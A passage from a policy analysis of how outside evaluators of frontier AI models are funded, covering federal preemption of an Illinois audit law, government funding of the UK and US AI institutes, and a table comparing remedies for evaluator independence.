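The bill might also displace the Illinois law. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on outside auditing of catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office names SB 315 as one of its targets. Evaluators who hire staff for the first Illinois audits in 2028 therefore can't be sure that those audits will take place under state rules.

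OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that already uses outside assessors has some reason to want its competitors to pay for them too. OpenAI's support is little evidence of whether it would accept an auditor someone else chose.

Unless Congress acts, the main national commitment is the White House document of September 2026, which is voluntary and leaves open who would pay.

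### Public money

A government can also pay evaluators directly or employ its own. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had substantially less. AI companies cannot cancel this funding, but ministers and legislators can, and a public institute may have no other large funder.

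An evaluator that replaced an AI company's funding with a government's would lose just as much from a cut of the same size. If the imaginary evaluator received 60% of its income from a government, a one-quarter cut in that funding would cost it $1.5 million a year. The cut might follow an election or a recession and have nothing to do with the evaluator's work. A government that wants its AI companies to grow quickly may also dislike a critical report nearly as much as the companies do.

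Support can change before any money arrives. According to King, an earlier draft of the federal legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI until 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to vote the money separately. The FRONTIER Act does not include the authorisation, but Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into several bills, and the authorisation may still be in another. An outside evaluator hoping for work from CAISI could not sensibly have hired anyone based on that earlier draft.

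Public money doesn't guarantee access either. King notes that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate AI companies, and the British institute has its own reasons to stay on good terms with them.

| Remedy | Loss of income | Renewal pressure | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Reduces the gap if new money exists | Falls as the gap shrinks | No help, unless the notice covers access |
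| Rolling advance or automatic closing grant | Covers part or all of the gap | Reduces it | No help |
| Staggered grants | Spreads the loss over several years | Smaller, but returns every year | No help |
| 20% cap | Protects at least 80% of income if only one sponsor leaves | Reduces it for each sponsor | No help |
| Publication rights | No help | Prevents a veto, but not fear of non-renewal | Lets the evaluator report a refusal |
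| Endowment | Strong protection | Removes it, unless the evaluator hopes for another gift | No help |
| Voluntary assessment fund | Spreads the risk, but companies can leave | Moves much of it to the administrator | Little help if a company leaves |
| Compulsory levy with assigned evaluators | Strong protection while the law lasts | Moves it from companies to the regulator | No help without a legal right of access |
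| Disclosure and cooling-off rules | No help | Makes it visible; reduces the pull of future jobs | No help |
| Illinois audit law | Secures total demand, but not any one auditor's contract | Remains, because the company chooses the auditor | Legal right for the auditor the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Secures total demand, but not any one verifier's contract | The licence gives some protection | Broad legal right for the verifier the company hires |
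| Government funding | Protects against companies, but not budget cuts | Moves it to the government | No help without a legal right of access |
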